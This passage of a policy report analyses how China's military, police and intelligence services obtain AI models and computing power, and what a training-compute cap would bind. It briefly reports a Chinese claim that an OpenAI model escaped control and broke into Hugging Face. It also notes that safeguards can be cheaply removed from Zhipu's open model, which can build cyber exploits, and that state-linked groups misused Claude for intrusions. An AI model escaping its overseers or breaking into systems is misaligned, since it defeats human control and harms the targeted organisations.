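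What these private firms do matters more for a limit on frontier training. iFlytek Digital works on speech and translation. PIESAT, another leading winner, processes satellite data, and JOUAV makes drones. Tengden sold the PLA's Rocket Force a complete combat drone, a product that only state groups used to supply. Of the companies CSET studied, 214 had less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum their shareholders had committed, and all but six were in the private group. Few could afford to train a frontier model, so a cap on such training would not affect their own work.

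### Commercial models on military networks

The PLA's large language models, by contrast, come from well-known commercial labs. In a report published in October 2025 (carried in full by The Jerusalem Post), Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek's models, and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. NORINCO had unveiled a military vehicle, the P60, that runs on DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometers per hour. Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons, had filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms deal with small, slow aircraft.

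Cheung and Lau found dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools from about six months of 2025. Private companies had won most of the contracts to build these tools. One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a firm from a coal-mining region that sells computers with Huawei chips and has clearance for classified work. The firm supplies the hardware that the army needs to run a model like DeepSeek, but did not train the model itself.

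Newer records come from two committees of the US House of Representatives, which published a joint report on Chinese models in November 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the PLA notices in it:

- In October 2024 the PLA wanted GLM, a family of models from the Beijing company Zhipu, to run on a military office network.
- In January 2026 it sought servers for a command information system that would support work with both Qwen and DeepSeek.
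- In May 2026 it asked for comments on a project to develop software and AI agents with four families of models: DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax. All four had to work on an internal network with no internet connection.
- In July 2026 it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practice attacks on computers, and asked for support for "intelligent penetration".

The May project is the most informative. The PLA wanted several models, so it was not relying on any one lab, but every model it named was commercial. If the PLA had an equally good model of its own, it would have had less reason to ask for these, although it might keep such a model for more secret work.

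The labs may also have closer contacts with the army, though the evidence for this is weaker than the procurement notices. The committees reported that people associated with a cyber intelligence bureau of the PLA had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what anyone discussed. Both committees' Republican chairmen want tighter restrictions on Chinese models, so they had a reason to make the visits look as suspicious as possible.

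Military researchers also use American models to train their own through distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger one's answers to many questions. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of which the Jamestown Foundation had compiled. Researchers in one PLA unit wanted help with sensitive military source code but could not put classified material into a foreign model. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries and ran it inside military networks. A Chinese limit on Chinese labs would not have stopped them, and their small model would have been far below any plausible cap.

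### How much the records prove

A tender shows what a buyer wanted, but neither a tender nor a patent shows that anyone has built a working system. Reuters could not establish whether all the products existed. Some of the claims are also hard to take at face value. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote that their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and a university that wants military funding has good reason to exaggerate. The 48-hour estimate is also suspiciously short, since it would give the planners about 17 seconds per scenario.

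PLA researchers have doubts about DeepSeek. In papers that Cheung and Lau collected, some wrote that its large R1 model is too big for small drones. The more compact V3 model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. The PLA is still debating whether these models work, so it doesn't yet depend on them very much.

The sums are small too. The 2,090 awards with a disclosed price came to $535.5 million over two years, about $256,000 each, while China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year. CSET's collection leaves out classified contracts, so the true total is certainly higher. Price is also a poor measure of dependence on models that anyone can download for free, since the PLA could use Alibaba's Qwen for all its planning without paying the company.

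Skeptics also argue that military-civil fusion works badly. Stokes lists several obstacles to the PLA's plans for AI, including a lack of skilled people, military departments that don't share with each other, and corruption. CSET reports that private firms still face high barriers and that the state groups remain shielded from competition for major weapons. But in its data, private bidders won 61 percent of the contracts they competed for, and state companies won 63 percent. The comparison is rough because the notices name only the three most competitive bidders, but the market doesn't look closed to private firms.

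In 2022 the robot maker Unitree joined Boston Dynamics and other firms in an open letter pledging not to arm their general-purpose robots. Chinese state media have since shown armed Unitree robot dogs in military drills. Unitree may have had no part in arming them, since a customer can bolt a rifle to a robot after buying it.

The American government doubts that such companies keep their distance from the military. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies that it believes support the Chinese military, and Tencent was already on it (The Straits Times, *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China's military*, 2026). The list has 188 companies, including Unitree (Stan, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies list*, 2026). It records an American judgment and doesn't show that any of these labs trained a model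 for the army.

A lab's attitude hardly affects whether the military can use its openly released models. Airbnb told the House committees that it runs a customized version of Qwen for customer support and has neither paid a Chinese developer nor made an agreement with one. A PLA unit can do the same, so a tender that names DeepSeek shows what the army needs but is little evidence of the company's loyalties.

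### What would survive a cap

Suppose China bans commercial labs from using more than 10^27 operations to train any new model, starting in January 2027. The army depends on the civilian sector for open models, contracted work and people, and the ban would affect each differently.

An army unit that has Kimi on an isolated network would keep it, because the files are on the unit's own disks and using them requires no permission from Moonshot. Nobody can recall a downloaded model. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) makes the same point about American businesses, since a user can adapt and rename a model until its origin is hard to trace. The unit could also train its copy further on data from exercises, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used for the original training.

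If a Chinese cap on training compute held, the best Chinese open models available to the army in 2029 would have been trained within that limit, though better methods would still improve them. The army could also download foreign models, as its researchers did with Meta's Llama, so a Chinese cap would work much better if the United States adopted one too.

How much this matters depends on how useful existing models already are, and for cyber operations they are very useful. According to the House committee, an American AI developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits by itself. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model that the committee says was deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars. A cap that began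 in 2027 would come too late to keep the ability to build such exploits from the PLA.

Most of the contracts would also survive a cap. Shanxi 100 Trust could keep selling servers, and JOUAV could keep selling drones. It would mainly disrupt deals in which a lab supplied the army directly with a new frontier model or gave it early access to one. Public records contain little evidence of such deals, though these are the deals the PLA would be most likely to keep secret.

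The cap would barely affect the people and universities that the arms industry shares with commercial AI companies. The same professors train students for DeepSeek and CETC. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a civilian institution with an international reputation in AI, won 15 of the contracts in CSET's data, and Tsinghua won seven. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* describes some of Shanghai Jiao Tong's projects, including a maritime "kill web", fast designs for underwater drones, and swarms that react better to changes in radio frequencies. None of these projects obviously needs a frontier model.

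A cap on commercial labs alone might send researchers and chips to the army. If a researcher could no longer train the largest models at Alibaba but could do so at a military institute, the institute would become a more attractive employer. Chips left idle by the cap might go there too. This is speculation, and many engineers would rather emigrate or work on smaller models than join a weapons program. Still, the case for limiting only the civilian side is weakest here, because it holds only if the people and chips the labs give up don't move elsewhere.

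The army depends on commercial labs for new general-purpose models, which matter most for planning, software and cyber attack. A general who saw American models pull ahead would want an exemption from the commitment or a training program of his own. Whether the military could run such a program depends on the computers it controls.

### The mobilization law

The National Defense Mobilization Law also gives the state a legal route to what commercial companies own. It governs how China turns civilian resources to military use in a crisis. In April 2026 the legislature took up the first draft revision since the law passed in 2010, and on August 28 it adopted a revised law of 82 articles, which came into force on October 1, according to Xinhua.

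Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* describes how the April draft would have affected AI companies. Articles 45 and 47 extended existing stockpiling and priority-supply duties to data and software. Article 46 promoted technical standards shared by civilian and military systems, which would make it easier to move a company's model onto an army network. Article 44 had mobilization agencies assess the security of military supply chains. Under Article 7, the state would build a data system to support mobilization.

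The legislature changed the draft mobilization law before adopting it. People's Daily reported that the August version added duties for organizations that the state surveys and required special mobilization measures to be necessary and reasonable. That version also contained rules on the collection, use and security of mobilization data, according to China Daily's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). According to CPPR's *China National Defense Mobilization law*, the adopted law commits the state to using advanced technology in mobilization and building up capabilities in emerging fields, which would probably include AI.

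In peacetime, the most concrete demand on companies is for information. Two Chinese law and defense scholars told China Military Online, the PLA's news site, that organizations now have a legal duty to provide data when the state surveys what the economy could contribute to a war. Once the state decides to mobilize, mobilization offices can also directly collect information they could not get through normal channels, if the mobilization committee at their level approves. An AI company might have to report how many chips it owns, where they are and who can operate them. A regulator would need nearly the same inventory to enforce a compute cap, although here the state would be compiling it to plan how to use the chips in a war.

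Hoffman concludes that Chinese law treats a model such as Kimi K3 as a "mobilizable asset". This fairly describes what the state could do in a war, but it doesn't prove that Moonshot works for the PLA today. The state's strongest powers depend on a formal decision to mobilize. The American government can also compel companies to put defense orders first, under the Defense Production Act.

The law's effect on a restraint commitment depends on what China has limited. If all the labs had obeyed a cap, the army could requisition only models that complied with it. But the revised law also has a chapter on requisitioning civilian resources, which would presumably include data centers. If the cap applied only to companies, the army could take over their computers in a crisis and start a training run larger than the cap allowed that same week.

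## AI in the intelligence service and the police

China's police buy AI from some of the same companies as the army, and its intelligence service probably does too, but a commitment that covered only the military would not bind either of them. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) oversees about two million police officers, and police bureaus publish research, file patents and shop for software at trade fairs. The intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security (MSS), does not disclose its size, and most of what outsiders know about its operations comes from leaks and foreign prosecutors.

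### What the police have

The Ministry of Public Security runs its own research institutes. The First Research Institute, in Beijing, helped develop China's electronic identity cards. The Third, in Shanghai, works on network security and tests other organizations' security products. Police universities also do research. *How Does DeepSeek Empower the Modernization of Public Security Work* (Lin, 2025), a paper from the People's Public Security University of China, presents DeepSeek's models as a remedy for slow responses and inefficient service.

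Police use of AI predates language models. Big-data analysis has been central to the ministry's work since 2012, according to *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025). The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China AI Justice Atlas* describes two nationwide surveillance projects, Skynet and Sharp Eyes, and predictive policing systems in Xinjiang and Zhejiang. It also mentions a "Kunpeng AI Police Team" that uses hundreds of AI models to detect fraud, prevent crime and investigate cases.

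The older systems could recognize a face or a number plate and raise an alert, but an officer in a command center still had to read the alerts and send somebody. Language models are now taking over this work too, according to DGAP, a German foreign policy institute. Cheung and Lau found police forces testing DeepSeek to combine case data, write incident reports and advise officers on the street, but most of these projects were still pilots in 2025. Local bureaus still relied on large numbers of people and mostly used DeepSeek to draft documents.

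The sales pitches are more ambitious. *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* (Wang, 2025) describes a conference in Beijing where companies advertised AI for policing and officers walked past a display of robot dogs. Plans from one Shanghai district call for cameras and drones that "automatically discover and intelligently enforce the law", according to the Californian broadcaster KION. In December 2025, the police academy in Fujian province published a patent document for a system to spot "potential mass incidents" (the official term for protests and riots) early. The system would combine acoustic sensors, surveillance cameras and official reports, according to *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* (AsiaNews, 2026).

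A patent doesn't prove that anyone uses the system, but police chiefs have a strong reason to want such a system. The South China Morning Post's *China’s police pledge to build ‘new quality combat capacity’* reports that in 2024 a senior official told Beijing's delegation to uphold the "security bottom line" of having no large public gatherings. An official with that target will probably buy any system marketed as giving a few hours' warning of a gathering.

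The police depend on commercial labs for much of this, but not all of it. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, name iFlytek as a major supplier of language models to the police, courts and prisons. They also found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models aren't good enough at Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean to monitor speech and writing in those languages. Companies have little reason to fix this because the market is small, so the state is paying for special models. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, funded the study, though much of the evidence comes from procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements.

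Few of these uses need a frontier model. A cap on training runs above 10^27 operations would not affect the cameras or the technology in the Fujian patent, and it probably would not affect the Uyghur language models. Critics of Chinese policing mostly object to how AI is used. Read literally, Xi's statement that AI must always remain under human control would cover a drone that enforces the law by itself, but neither government has suggested that he was talking about the police.

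One police product probably falls under China's 2023 generative AI measures because it serves the public. The Shanghai police, guided by the MPS, developed an anti-fraud app that uses a language model to answer citizens' questions, according to *China Launches Official LLM-Powered 'National Anti-Fraud AI' App*.

### What leaks and indictments reveal about the MSS

The best view of how the MSS buys its technology came from a leak at i-Soon, a Shanghai hacking contractor. In February 2024 somebody posted more than 570 of the company's files, including chat logs, contract books and lists of employees. The BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence service, wrote four reports on the files and described an industry of private companies that carry out cyber attacks for state bodies.

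The police were at least as important to i-Soon as the spies. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) came first on the client list on i-Soon's website, which also included 11 provincial-level security bureaus, according to PBS's *Leaked hacking files show Chinese spying on citizens and foreigners alike*. i-Soon's targets included foreign governments and telecoms companies as well as online gambling firms inside China. The French security company HarfangLab says i-Soon was a certified supplier to the MPS's cyber security bureau and had clearance for secret work. The MPS therefore buys foreign intelligence too, and a commitment that covered only the Ministry of State Security (MSS) would miss part of China's spying.

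In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two MPS officers. They alleged that the company had worked for at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries and charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. i-Soon did some break-ins at a bureau's request, but it also stole data on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. In a leaked chat from July 2022, one employee wrote, "Military and diplomatic targets are good to sell." In the same chat, two employees who wanted 100,000 yuan a month complained that clients were offering only 70,000 to 80,000.

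An order from the minister to his own officers would not necessarily stop a contractor that steals data without being asked. The order would also have to cover the contractor, and officers would have to refuse the data it offered them.

The files are mainly evidence about organization. They date from before AI agents could do much hacking and contain little information about the models the MSS uses today. The essay *Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community* (2024) suggested that the exposure might lead to investigations and reforms of the contracting system, so the services may also have changed how they buy from contractors.

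More recent evidence about AI comes mostly from the American companies whose models the hackers used. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used its model Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. The company had high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state but did not name a ministry. In September 2026 it described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to search for unknown flaws in software and had found several in a major security product (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. They may have been working for a state agency, hoping to impress one, or working for themselves.

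OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the company banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts "likely originating from China", which falls short of attributing them to the Ministry of State Security. AI companies can see what a user typed but usually not who paid for the work. They also see only the use of their own models, so if a state security bureau runs DeepSeek on its own computers, no American company will have a record of it.

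Martin also mentions leaked technical documents that appear to describe a state-backed platform for rehearsing cyber attacks on the critical infrastructure of neighboring countries. The platform might also be used to train AI to support such attacks. If the documents are genuine, part of the Chinese state may be developing its own AI for offensive work instead of only using AI built by others. Martin does not name the agency behind the platform.

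### Why these services are the hard case

Arms control agreements usually limit weapons that one country could use against another. They rarely mention intelligence services directly, because governments rely on their spies to check whether the other side is complying. Police work is even less relevant to these agreements. A system that predicts protests in Fujian does not threaten the United States, so American negotiators have little reason to make a concession to limit it, however much it matters to people there.

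China's spying abroad threatens other countries, but Beijing routinely denies carrying out cyber attacks. It can still promise not to do something it denies doing, as it did in 2015 when it pledged not to steal commercial secrets online. But the denial makes a detailed agreement difficult, since China can't easily discuss how much human supervision its hacking software should have while denying that the software exists.

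The people who do this work are also several steps removed from Beijing. Local police bureaus answer to the Ministry of Public Security, but also to local Party committees and governments, which provide much of their money. The MSS also works through provincial departments. In March 2024, for example, American prosecutors charged seven hackers and tied them to the state security department of Hubei province. An instruction to stop using a certain kind of AI would have to pass from either ministry to the province, often to a city, and then to a contractor whose business already involves breaking other countries' laws.

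Suppose a provincial bureau hires a company to read a foreign ministry's email. The company uses an AI agent, which spreads further than anyone intended and shuts down a hospital's computers. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 ought to handle this kind of accident. But the contractor may not want to tell the bureau, and the bureau may not want to tell Beijing. If Beijing does find out, it can use the channel only by admitting to an operation it would normally deny.

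The promises that governments might plausibly make would affect the two ministries very differently:

| Promise | Effect on the police | Effect on the MSS |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on "military" AI | None | None |
| Cap on training compute for everyone in China | Small, since most police systems don't need frontier models | Larger, through the models it can buy or download |
| Human approval of important decisions | Could limit automatic enforcement and arrests | Hard to apply to software inside a foreign network |
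| No AI attacks on hospitals or power grids | Would apply to police hacking too | Relevant, if it also covers contractors |
| Joint work against criminal misuse of AI | The police would carry out much of it | The MSS might share intelligence |

A compute cap has the best chance of reaching the MSS because it limits what anyone can train, whatever the purpose. The cap would need to cover state bodies, and someone would need to know where their computers are. Even a cap on commercial labs alone would affect the MSS much as it would the army, by slowing the improvement of open models, though it wouldn't remove those already downloaded. Better models help people find flaws in software, so the slowdown would probably affect the MSS more than a police force that wants help with paperwork.

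A promise to work together against criminals may be the easiest to get. In March 2026, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published a collection of essays on the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal groups, including one on whether China and the United States can contain the risk together. The Ministry of Public Security is used to such arrangements, having concluded more than 200 agreements on police and security cooperation since 2006, according to *China's Police and Security Cooperation Agreements* (Zhuang, Greitens and Waltz, 2026). In November 2023, the United States lifted export restrictions on the ministry's forensic science institute as China agreed to resume cooperation against fentanyl. But an agreement to act against criminals would not restrict the ministry's own use of AI.

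### Could the MSS enforce restraint?

The powers that make the intelligence service and the police hard to restrain would also help them enforce a commitment on others. A regulator such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can read the documents that a company files. If a company hid a large training run, someone would have to find the data center, question the engineers and compare the electricity bills with the company's account, which is the kind of work that China's intelligence service and police do routinely.

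The police are also gaining authority over AI. In summer 2026 the Ministry of Public Security, which had already co-written some AI rules, replaced its 2018 rules on internet inspections. The new rules bring data processing and algorithms more explicitly within the scope of police inspections, according to MLex's *China expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026). The state can also keep track of people who work on AI. Founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies now need permission to travel abroad, according to the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026).

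The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, appears to want a larger role for the state. In a September 2026 article, he called for stronger security reviews and an AI security supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings. He also called for faster progress on laws covering AI research, development and use, according to China Daily. Such laws would go well beyond the generative AI measures, which don't cover models that a company keeps to itself. Chen can cite Xi, who told the Politburo around the start of 2026 that China should build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to deal with dangers including "technological loss of control" (技术失控), according to an essay in the CAC's magazine.

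The Ministry of State Security (MSS), which guards against foreign and technological threats, might come to see an uncontrolled AI model as one of them. It would then have the motive and the means to make Chinese labs comply with a limit on AI, and perhaps the influence to persuade Xi to set one.

The ministry's warnings so far give this only modest support, because most of them concern foreigners and data. In July 2025 it warned that malicious actors could turn AI into a "hidden weapon" for disinformation and theft (Global Times, *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused*, 2025). A month later it warned about false and biased training data (Zou, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*, 2025). In June 2026 it warned about relay services that give Chinese users access to American models and might leak their data (The Star, *Leaks and backdoors*,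 2026). The ministry published these warnings on the same WeChat account as its cautionary tales about spies. In one of those tales, retold in the Jamestown Foundation's *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness*, an attractive blogger tries to pay a student in Tibet to film near military sites.

The Chinese text of Chen's article lists six risks: political rumors, automated cyber attacks, espionage, foreign technology controls, disruption to social governance and changes in warfare. Loss of control is not on the list. The closest he comes is a remark, under social governance, that it is hard to assign responsibility when systems make decisions automatically. On warfare, he writes that whoever has algorithms for finer perception and more precise strikes will hold the initiative on the battlefield, which is an argument for more military AI. In the part that Cowhig (2026) translated,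 Chen calls security the "baseline requirement" for AI but innovation its "primary driving force".

Ryan and colleagues argue that "AI safety" in China means the safety of the state. They describe a 2025 national standard that requires companies to test a model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk and to screen its training data for illegal or undesirable content. The standard shows that China can impose precise technical duties on AI companies. But a model could pass by refusing to discuss prohibited subjects and still be very good at hacking into power stations' computer systems.

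Their account slightly oversimplifies the government as a whole. Martin reports that the day after Chen's article appeared, the CAC released a new version of its AI governance framework, which identifies loss of control as a core risk. The framework is only guidance. The CAC's magazine also said that in July 2026 an OpenAI model that had escaped control broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. So officials in Beijing do fear losing control of AI, but the CAC, a civilian regulator, expresses that fear more clearly than the intelligence service does.

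The Ministry of State Security (MSS) would probably police a compute cap if Xi ordered it to, since security services enforce plenty of rules they didn't ask for. A bigger problem is that the MSS, like the Ministry of Public Security, would be policing companies whose products it wants. Inspectors who discovered an unusually capable hacking model might prefer to use it themselves. Something similar has happened with software flaws. Since 2021 companies have had to report new flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that these reports also reach part of the MSS, which can use a flaw to break into foreign computers before anyone fixes it.

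The Ministry of State Security could also do little to monitor the army's compliance, because the army has its own counter-intelligence and disciplinary bodies under the Central Military Commission. The ministry could watch the commercial labs and perhaps the defense conglomerates, but it would have no right to enter the National University of Defense Technology and count its chips.

Strict secret enforcement against the commercial labs would still be worth a lot to someone who mainly fears the AI itself. It would do less for a foreign government that wants proof, because the MSS also exists to stop Chinese citizens from passing secrets abroad. If an engineer told an American diplomat about an illegal training run, the MSS might well shut down the run and would almost certainly arrest the engineer.

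## Military-run supercomputers

An inspector who got into the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha would find many chips to count. The university belongs to the PLA, but it also built some of the national supercomputers that Chinese companies and scientists use. Those machines can do a lot of smaller AI work, but they are far too slow to train a frontier model, so the army could not use them to get around a cap on civilian labs.

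### How the army got into supercomputing

The university produced China's first supercomputer, Yinhe, in 1983, and Asian Scientist's *The Race To Exascale* attributes the country's later success to decades of such work. China had little choice but to build its own. Even in the 1990s, it could not buy abroad the high-end computers its weather forecasters and energy prospectors needed, according to China Science Daily's *三十年再出发，中国计算产业打响新的关键一役* (2026). The army also needed them to design weapons, and it had engineers who could build them.

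The university became famous for its Tianhe supercomputers. Tianhe-1A, in Tianjin, became the world's fastest computer in 2010. Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, took first place in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers in 2013 with 33.86 petaflops, or about 34 million billion calculations per second. A third national center with a Tianhe machine opened in Changsha.

These centers are partly civilian. Guangdong province, the city of Guangzhou, the military university and the civilian Sun Yat-sen University founded the Guangzhou center together, with support from the Ministry of Science and Technology, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *The National Supercomputing Center*. Most of the everyday work also appears to be civilian. The Tianjin center runs more than 20,000 computing jobs a day for over 10,000 users, including companies developing new drugs, according to a local radio report, 天津广播's *天河AI算力赋能各行各业*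 (2026).

### Export restrictions and secrecy

The early Tianhe machines relied on American chips. Tianhe-2 had 16,000 nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer), each with two Intel processors and three Intel accelerators, according to *Conceptual and Technical Challenges for High Performance Computing* (2020).

In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put the university and the three centers on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a license to sell them American technology. The Federal Register notice (2015) said Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 were believed to be in use for "nuclear explosive activities". The university then replaced the Intel accelerators in Tianhe-2 with its own design, which nearly doubled the machine's speed. The restrictions therefore did not stop the program, though they may have delayed it.

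In April 2021 the department added seven more organizations (Federal Register, 2021). Four were the national centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. The other three were chip designers, including Phytium, a Tianjin company with close ties to the military university.

By then China had stopped entering its best machines in the world ranking. Qian Depei, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said in CCTV's *中国超算重回世界第一，说明什么？* (2026) that China had a machine capable of taking first place in 2019 but stayed out from that year "for various reasons". Most outsiders assume it wanted to avoid provoking more sanctions.

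China returned in June 2026 with LineShine, a computer in Shenzhen that entered the TOP500 ranking in first place with 2.198 exaflops (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops). It is officially a civilian machine. Its chief designer, Lu Yutong, works at Sun Yat-sen University, according to the university's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026), but she trained at the military university and later ran the Guangzhou center. The November 2026 ranking contained no other big new Chinese system (TOP500, 2026).

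China's own list isn't much more open. The November 2026 edition, which 赵 (2026) describes in *2026中国高性能计算机TOP100榜单发布*, includes two exascale machines from an unnamed vendor and a slower one at an unnamed center. Machines listed under the military university's name account for only 1.10 percent of the total performance, or roughly 67 petaflops, nearly all of it from Tianhe-2. The university's newest large machine is therefore either missing from the list or on it without its maker's name.

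Yet its specifications are public, because scientists who use a machine describe it in their papers. In *Unfolding an Atomistic World*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used four large Chinese computers to simulate how the steel in nuclear reactors ages. One was Tianhe-3, which has more than 110,000 nodes and a theoretical peak of 1.6 exaflops. Each node has one MT-3000, a processor that the military university designed.

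### Why the headline speed misleads

Supercomputer rankings measure how fast a computer solves equations with 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 digits. Simulating an explosion requires that accuracy because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. AI training tolerates rounding, so labs mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. AI chips have special circuits that process these shorter numbers many times faster.

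Nvidia's H100, a chip that American labs have used widely since 2023, does about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second and about 990 trillion 16-bit ones, nearly 15 times as many. The MT-3000 gains much less, going from 11.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second to 32.4 trillion 16-bit ones. *LifeTrain* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a 16-bit peak of 8.1 trillion for one of the processor's four accelerator clusters, and the 32.4 trillion is four times that. Tianhe-3 looks equivalent to 24,000 H100s by its headline speed, but it is closer to 3,600 for AI training.

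LineShine has a similar weakness. On a test that allows lower-precision numbers, it reached 7.92 exaflops, only 3.6 times its headline speed, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). El Capitan, an American machine at a nuclear weapons laboratory, reached 9.2 times its headline speed.

Memory is another problem. Lu and colleagues could use only 20 gigabytes per cluster, and the cluster read it at about 30 gigabytes per second. An H100 reads its memory more than 100 times as fast.

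### Thirty years for one training run

Suppose the CMC ordered the university to train a frontier model using all of Tianhe-3. Developers rarely publish how much computing they use for training, but outsiders estimate that the largest training runs of 2025 took around 5 × 10^26 operations. A reasonable guess for 2026 is therefore 10^27, though that may be low.

The machine's peak speed is about 3.6 × 10^18 operations per second, from 110,000 processors that each perform 32.4 trillion. No training run reaches this peak, because processors spend time waiting for data. The share of the peak that a run reaches is called utilization.

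Lu and colleagues at Beihang University trained the version of Meta's Llama 2 with about 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 1,024 clusters, processing 112,791 tokens, or word fragments, per second. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the run performed about 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second, or 55 percent of the peak.

That is a very good result, but 1,024 clusters are only 256 processors. Tianhe-3 has over 400 times as many, and keeping them all busy on one model would be much harder because the clusters exchange data at only 3.7 gigabytes per second and parts fail often in a machine of that size. Even 30 percent utilization is probably an overestimate.

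At 30 percent utilization, Tianhe-3 would do about 1.07 × 10^18 useful operations per second. Training a model that requires 10^27 operations would therefore take about 935 million seconds, or about 30 years.

Other machines do better, but not by enough:

| Computer | 16-bit speed assumed | Days at 30% utilization | Days at 55% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-3 | 3.6 exaflops | 10,800 | 5,900 |
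| New Sunway | 5.7 exaflops | 6,800 | 3,700 |
| LineShine | 7.9 exaflops | 4,900 | 2,700 |
| 100,000 Chinese accelerator cards | 30 exaflops | 1,300 | 700 |
| 100,000 H100s | 99 exaflops | 390 | 210 |

The figure for New Sunway, from another of China's supercomputer families, comes from the processor speed and node count in *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025). LineShine's figure is its result on the mixed-precision test, not a theoretical peak, so the table may slightly understate its relative performance. Even if the three supercomputers could work as one, they would need more than six years at 30 percent.

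The row for Chinese cards is modeled on the Sugon 8000, which China Science Daily describes as the first all-Chinese system with 100,000 cards. The speed of 300 trillion operations per second per card is an assumption, roughly the speed of Nvidia's older A100. With cards three times as fast, the system would finish in about 14 months.

The size of the training run matters more than utilization. If better methods cut the computing needed for a frontier model tenfold, Tianhe-3 would need three years instead of 30. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 3.14 × 10^23 operations, according to *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022). Tianhe-3 could repeat that in three and a half days.

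DeepSeek published the size of its V3 model, released in December 2024, and the amount of text used to train it. These figures imply that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Tianhe-3 would need about five weeks for that at 30 percent utilization, or three and a half months at 10 percent. The lower utilization may be more realistic, because V3's design requires processors to exchange a lot of data. So the army could probably train a model like the best Chinese one of two years ago on a machine its own university designed. But it can download better models for free, so it has little reason to train its own unless it distrusts commercial models or loses access to new ones.

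The military's Tianhe-3 is small compared with what Chinese companies have. Its capacity of 3.6 exaflops is slightly more than that of China Telecom's AI center in Changsha, which has 3 exaflops according to Hunan Daily's *当世界计算大会开始“上天入海”* (2026). China National Radio reported that China's total AI computing capacity was about 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026. If that figure and Tianhe-3's both refer to 16-bit arithmetic, as is usual in China, Tianhe-3 accounts for less than 0.2 percent of the total.

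### What the machines are good for

Military-run supercomputers could easily handle fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. If an army unit wanted to fine-tune a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens of exercise reports, 256 of Tianhe-3's processors would finish in about two days at 30 percent utilization. Lu and colleagues have already run a short training test on a model of that size, which they split into 48 stages because no single cluster could hold it.

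Running models is more awkward, because a cluster has to read the whole model from memory to write each token. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes, so a cluster reading 30 gigabytes per second would produce about two tokens per second for one user. Splitting the model across clusters and handling many requests at once would help. *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026) describes an attempt to make language models run faster on the new Tianhe. But an army that wants a chatbot for its staff would do better to buy a few hundred ordinary AI chips.

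Scientific AI suits these computers better. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports that LineShine and a second exascale machine with about 45,000 accelerators were used to train models that predict the forces between atoms. These models are much smaller than a frontier chatbot, but they might be more useful to a weapons designer.

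The supercomputers are best at simulation. Designers of warheads, missiles and submarines need 64-bit precision, and China's warhead designers depend on computers because the country has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1996. A limit on AI training would not affect any of this work. The United States could hardly object, since it uses its own El Capitan supercomputer to simulate nuclear weapons.

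### Who decides, and would a register count them?

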